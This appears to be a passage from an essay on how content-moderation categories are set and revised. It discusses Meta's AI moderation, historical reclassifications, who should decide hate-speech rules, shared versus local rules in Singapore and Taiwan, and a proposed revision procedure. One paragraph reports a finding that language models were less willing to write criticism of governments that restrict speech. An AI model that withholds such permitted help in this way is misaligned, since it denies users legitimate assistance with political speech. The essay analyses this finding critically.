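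In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that mistakes had become harder to correct. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays their accounts of "skeleton teams", some with only half their former staff. One employee tried to raise a problem with other teams and found that they no longer existed. The employees said the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. One added that even users who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach a person who can help.

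Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and can appeal. It said that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations.

Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes and users get 40 corrected, leaving 60. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes makes 87, but if users get only 20 of those corrected, 67 remain. Meta's figures don't include corrections, and because they are averages, they can't show whether Somali speakers are better or worse off. The employees' accounts are also limited evidence, because they come from a few unnamed people at a company that is cutting jobs and include no error rates. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, had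 already asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. Those results would help, especially if Meta also published how many appeals succeed and how long they take.

Losing reviewers may affect the categories too. A reviewer who has to reject five sensible appeals in a morning can tell the policy team, if one still exists, that the rule is wrong. A language model could also flag such cases, perhaps more consistently, but only if someone sets it up to do so and reads the results.

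### Three official classifications that changed

Psychiatrists, librarians and government statisticians have all revised disputed categories under public pressure.

| | Homosexuality as a mental disorder | The heading "Illegal aliens" | US race and ethnicity categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Protests by gay activists | A proposal from students and librarians | Requests for a Middle Eastern category, and trouble with the old questions |
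| Procedure | Committee review, trustees' vote, members' referendum | Staff review and a public survey | Tests, a working group and public comment |
| Duration | About four years | About seven years | Less than two years, starting about seven years after the main test |
| Main opponents | Psychoanalysts | Republicans in Congress | Some Afro-Latino groups |

In 1970, gay activists began disrupting meetings of the American Psychiatric Association, whose diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a disorder. Robert Spitzer, who sat on the committee responsible for the manual's terms, arranged for activists to present their case to it. He then proposed that any condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or generally impairs a person's ability to function socially. He concluded that homosexuality by itself did neither, and the association's trustees removed it from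 the manual in December 1973.

The opponents, including the psychoanalysts Charles Socarides and Irving Bieber, believed that homosexuality resulted from disturbed development and that treatment could help. They thought the trustees had given in to political pressure, so they forced a referendum. In 1974 the members upheld the decision by 5,854 votes to 3,810. Deciding what counts as a disorder partly means deciding which conditions are bad for a person, so the old entry contained a value judgment too, though people still cite the vote as evidence that politics settled a scientific question. Spitzer's test at least made the value judgment explicit, and others could apply the test to the rest of the manual. As a compromise, the manual kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their homosexuality until 1987.

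The Library of Congress writes subject headings that libraries in many countries use. In 2014, students and librarians at Dartmouth College asked it to replace "Illegal aliens" with "Undocumented immigrants", because they thought calling a person illegal was dehumanising. The Library declined at first, then announced in March 2016 that it would use "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". House Republicans objected that the old heading matched the language of federal law, and tried to preserve it through a spending bill. The Library ran a public survey that summer but made no change until November 2021, when it chose "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration".

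The final wording was a compromise, since it describes the immigration as illegal but not the person. The Library could probably have reached it years earlier by setting a deadline for a decision after the survey. During the delay, some libraries changed the heading in their own catalogues, which made the shared system less uniform.

The US Office of Management and Budget sets the race and ethnicity categories for federal statistics. Its 1997 standard counted people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa as white and treated Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race. In 2015 the Census Bureau tested alternatives on a sample of 1.2 million households. The results favoured combining the race and ethnicity questions and adding a Middle Eastern or North African category, but the government made neither change for the 2020 census. A new working group started in 2022, published proposals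 in January 2023 and received more than 20,000 comments. The Office adopted both changes in March 2024.

Some Afro-Latino groups opposed the combined question because they expected many Black Latinos to tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and disappear from counts of Black people. Supporters answered that respondents could tick several boxes and that many Latinos hadn't recognised themselves in the old list of races. This procedure is the best model for a filter team because the statisticians tested the wording before adopting it, published their reasons and planned regular reviews. It also shows that good test results can go unused for years if nobody has to act on them.

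### Who should decide?

Legislators have the clearest democratic mandate, and people who lose a vote can try to reverse it at the next election. But hate rules protect people whom majorities may dislike, and free speech protects critics of the government, so it is risky to let a governing majority write the rules for either. American law also leaves legislators little room. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court reasoned in Moody v. NetChoice that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to their feeds, and that the First Amendment protects those choices.

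John Rawls thought the kind of reason matters as well as who decides. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he argued that citizens should support political decisions with reasons they can reasonably expect others to accept as free and equal citizens. "Catholicism is true" fails this test as a reason for protecting Catholics from insult, but "people should be able to take part in public life without facing contempt for their faith" may pass. The opposing reason, "people should be free to criticise powerful churches", may pass too, so the test excludes some bad arguments without resolving the dispute about the line on Mass. Some religious citizens also object that it requires them to leave out their real reasons.

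Rawls applied public reason to political debate by judges, officials and candidates, not to churches, universities or other private associations. A museum's filter clearly falls outside that scope, but the largest platforms are harder to place. Brown quotes the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who holds that any company controlling a public forum must respect the neutrality that free expression requires.

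The people a rule affects often notice problems that others miss, as the woman with the dance floor video did. Sandra Harding developed a version of this idea in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1992), arguing that research becomes more objective when it starts from the lives of marginalised people, because it then questions assumptions that better-placed people take for granted. She didn't claim that members of a group are automatically right, and she thought outsiders could learn to start from those lives too.

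Harding's argument is a good reason to consult affected groups early but a weaker reason to let them decide. Members of a group disagree, as the annotators who judged reclaimed slurs did, so the company would have to choose whom to listen to. Often several groups are affected. Trans women and women who want single-sex spaces may each regard themselves as the vulnerable side, and the company would settle much of the dispute in advance by deciding which is marginalised.

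A panel of randomly chosen citizens could consider whether a filter should protect political opinion. Its members would have time to learn the details, and nobody could choose them for their views. Ireland tried a similar panel on a closely related subject, same-sex marriage. Its Constitutional Convention had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, after hearing from experts and campaigners on both sides, 79% of its members voted to recommend allowing same-sex marriage, and voters approved it in a referendum two years later. Critics can reply that whoever picks the speakers and writes the questions has a lot of influence, and that people who weren't selected never agreed to be bound by the result. Ireland's referendum addressed the second objection, but a platform with billions of users can hardly hold one for every definition.

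Experts know which threats are credible, what a word means in a dialect and how often a model will misapply a clause. The Oversight Board is a panel of this kind. But expertise in language or law doesn't give anyone special authority on whether an insult to a church is worse than an insult to a political party. Experts also tend to share an education and a social class, so their agreement may reflect that background.

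Each user or community could set its own rules. A gay forum and a religious forum can each write rules that suit their members, without persuading the other. Brown suggests that states could support a variety of online forums through competition law or public grants without controlling how any of them ranks posts. But a community's rules also affect people outside it. A forum that allows calls to drive Dalits out of a town harms Dalits who have never visited the forum. Members of a community also have unequal power. The Global Network Initiative argues that a platform that leaves moderation to its communities remains responsible for how its tools shape them.

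Chantal Mouffe would distrust any of these procedures if it were presented as a way to end the argument. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), she argued that every political consensus rests on power and excludes someone. On her view, democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. This suggests that a company should publish the losing side's case and make the decision easy to reopen, though it doesn't settle which rule the company should adopt.

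A large platform could divide the work between these groups. Affected people would report what a rule does to them, experts would check that reviewers and models can apply it, and the law would set outer limits. A random panel seems to have the best claim to make the remaining value judgment, mainly because the company can't choose members who will agree with it. A small charity doesn't need any of this, since people who dislike its rules can easily go elsewhere.

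### Same-sex marriage in Singapore and Taiwan

A category scheme could apply everywhere or differ from place to place, whoever sets it. Chu and colleagues suggest that Singapore and Taiwan may need different labels for same-sex marriage, for example. Taiwan has allowed same-sex couples to marry since 2019. Singapore's parliament voted in 2022 to decriminalise sex between men, but at the same time amended the constitution to protect its definition of marriage as between a man and a woman from court challenges.

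Suppose a company runs a chatbot in both places. It could use one shared rule that forbids contempt for people but allows arguments about laws. Or it could let each local operator restrict arguments against that country's marriage law as too divisive. (Neither country's marriage law requires this.)

| Text | Shared rule | Local rule in Singapore | Local rule in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The law should let two women marry." | Allowed | Restricted | Allowed |
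| "Marriage should only be between a man and a woman." | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |
| "Gay couples are vermin." | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The local rules would silence many people in both places. In surveys published by the Pew Research Center in 2023, 45% of adults in each place favoured legal same-sex marriage, while 51% opposed it in Singapore and 43% in Taiwan. Public opinion differed far less than the law did, so an operator who relied on the law would misjudge local values in both places.

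Defenders of local rules can answer that Singapore's government sees careful limits on divisive speech as part of keeping the peace in a religiously mixed city, and that a company in California has no better right to set those limits. A shared rule also expresses a value, that open argument about marriage is worth the offence it causes. Some gay people in Taiwan would say that the second sentence in the table denies their equality, and some conservative parents in Singapore would say that the first sentence has no place in a chatbot their children use.

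The European civic freedoms organisation ECNL would start from international law, and describes human rights as a common baseline for developers, regulators and civil society (ECNL, 2025). That baseline supports letting both sides speak. It doesn't settle the dispute over same-sex marriage, because the UN Human Rights Committee decided in 2002 that the main treaty on civil and political rights doesn't oblige states to recognise such marriages. Singapore hasn't ratified that treaty, so its government can also reject the baseline.

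Local restrictions may affect users in other places. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested widely used models from five companies with requests that included critical flyers and poems, and found that the models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict speech. The finding doesn't prove that local laws caused the difference. But if a model is this cautious wherever its user lives, a student in Taipei has more trouble getting help with a flyer criticising a repressive government than with one criticising a tolerant government.

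A filter also needs local knowledge of language under either kind of rule. Chu and colleagues point out that *xífù* (媳婦) commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. A filter using the wrong regional meaning could mistake a Taiwanese woman's post about her daughter-in-law for one about her wife. Taiwanese annotators would correct this error without changing the definition of hate.

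The best arrangement here is probably one shared rule against contempt, with local annotators to interpret the words. If a government or operator insists on a further restriction, the company could list it separately, limit it to that place and tell users where the demand came from. A Singaporean user would then know that the chatbot had left out an argument, and could look for it elsewhere.

### A revision cycle

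Most companies could revise their categories with a fairly simple procedure. Suppose the platform that removed the dance floor video is considering an exception for reclaimed slurs.

1. *Trigger.* Reviewers get a third option besides "correct" and "wrong", for verdicts that follow the rule but seem unjust. When they have used it 50 times for one rule, the platform has to reopen the rule. A new law or a well-supported petition does the same.
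2. *Notice.* The platform publishes the present wording, the proposed wording and some posts whose verdicts would change.
3. *Comment.* Anyone has 60 days to respond. The platform also contacts people who would lose by the change, here disabled users who want the word gone. It weighs the arguments and doesn't count the replies, because an organised campaign can send thousands.
4. *Test on past cases.* A mixed panel labels 2,000 old posts, and the platform runs the filter on them under both wordings.
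5. *Reasons.* By a fixed date, the platform decides and publishes its reasons, the test results and the best case against its decision.
6. *Review date.* The platform looks at the rule again after 18 months, even if nobody complains.

The test gives people something definite to argue about. Suppose the new wording allows 180 posts that the old one blocked, and the panel considers 150 of them friendly and 30 insulting. If *c* is the harm of a wrongly blocked post and *m* is the harm of a missed insult, the change is worthwhile when 150*c* > 30*m*, that is, when a missed insult is less than five times as bad as a wrongly blocked post. The school that considered it four times as bad would narrowly accept the exception.

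The full cycle might take six months, which is far too slow for a new spelling of an old slur. The platform could add spellings at once and keep the full procedure for changes to definitions, exceptions and protected groups. In an emergency it could change a definition first and consult afterwards, as long as the change expired after, say, 90 days unless the platform confirmed it. Users can't learn rules that keep changing, so a petition that repeats arguments the platform answered three months ago shouldn't reopen the question.

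### What happens to the old labels

When the platform adopts the exception, its stored examples still follow the old rule. An annotator who marked "The cripples have taken over the dance floor" as hate last year may have been right under the definition at the time. The team should keep the old label, record which version of the rule it belongs to and add a new label beside it. Instead of relabeling everything, the team can start with the posts that contain a listed slur, then check a random sample of the rest for unexpected effects.

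A trained classifier keeps applying the old definition until the team retrains it on the new labels. A classifier that reads a written policy gets the new wording immediately, but its training may still bias it towards the old definition. According to heise online, Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Those decisions followed the rules in force at the time, so after a definition changes, some of them would train a model to give the wrong answer. As models take over more of the reviewing, humans will also make fewer decisions under the new rules that could replace the old ones.

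A new definition also makes figures from before and after the change hard to compare. Suppose the platform removes 1,000 posts as hate in March, introduces the exception on 1 April and removes 850 that month. Hate seems to have fallen by 15%. But suppose the team also runs the old rule on April's posts and finds that it would have removed 1,040. Hate by the old definition then rose by 4%, and the new rule accounts for 190 fewer removals. American statisticians faced the same problem after the 1997 standard let people choose more than one race. The National Center for Health Statistics produced "bridged" population figures, which estimated how people who chose several races would have answered under the old system, so that researchers could still compare death rates over time.

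A platform that changes a rule can reasonably refuse to reopen every past removal, because users had to follow the rule that applied at the time and few would want a three-year-old joke restored. But penalties on accounts still do harm after the rule has changed. If the platform gave the woman a strike for her caption, it should delete the strike when it adopts the exception, without waiting for her to appeal.
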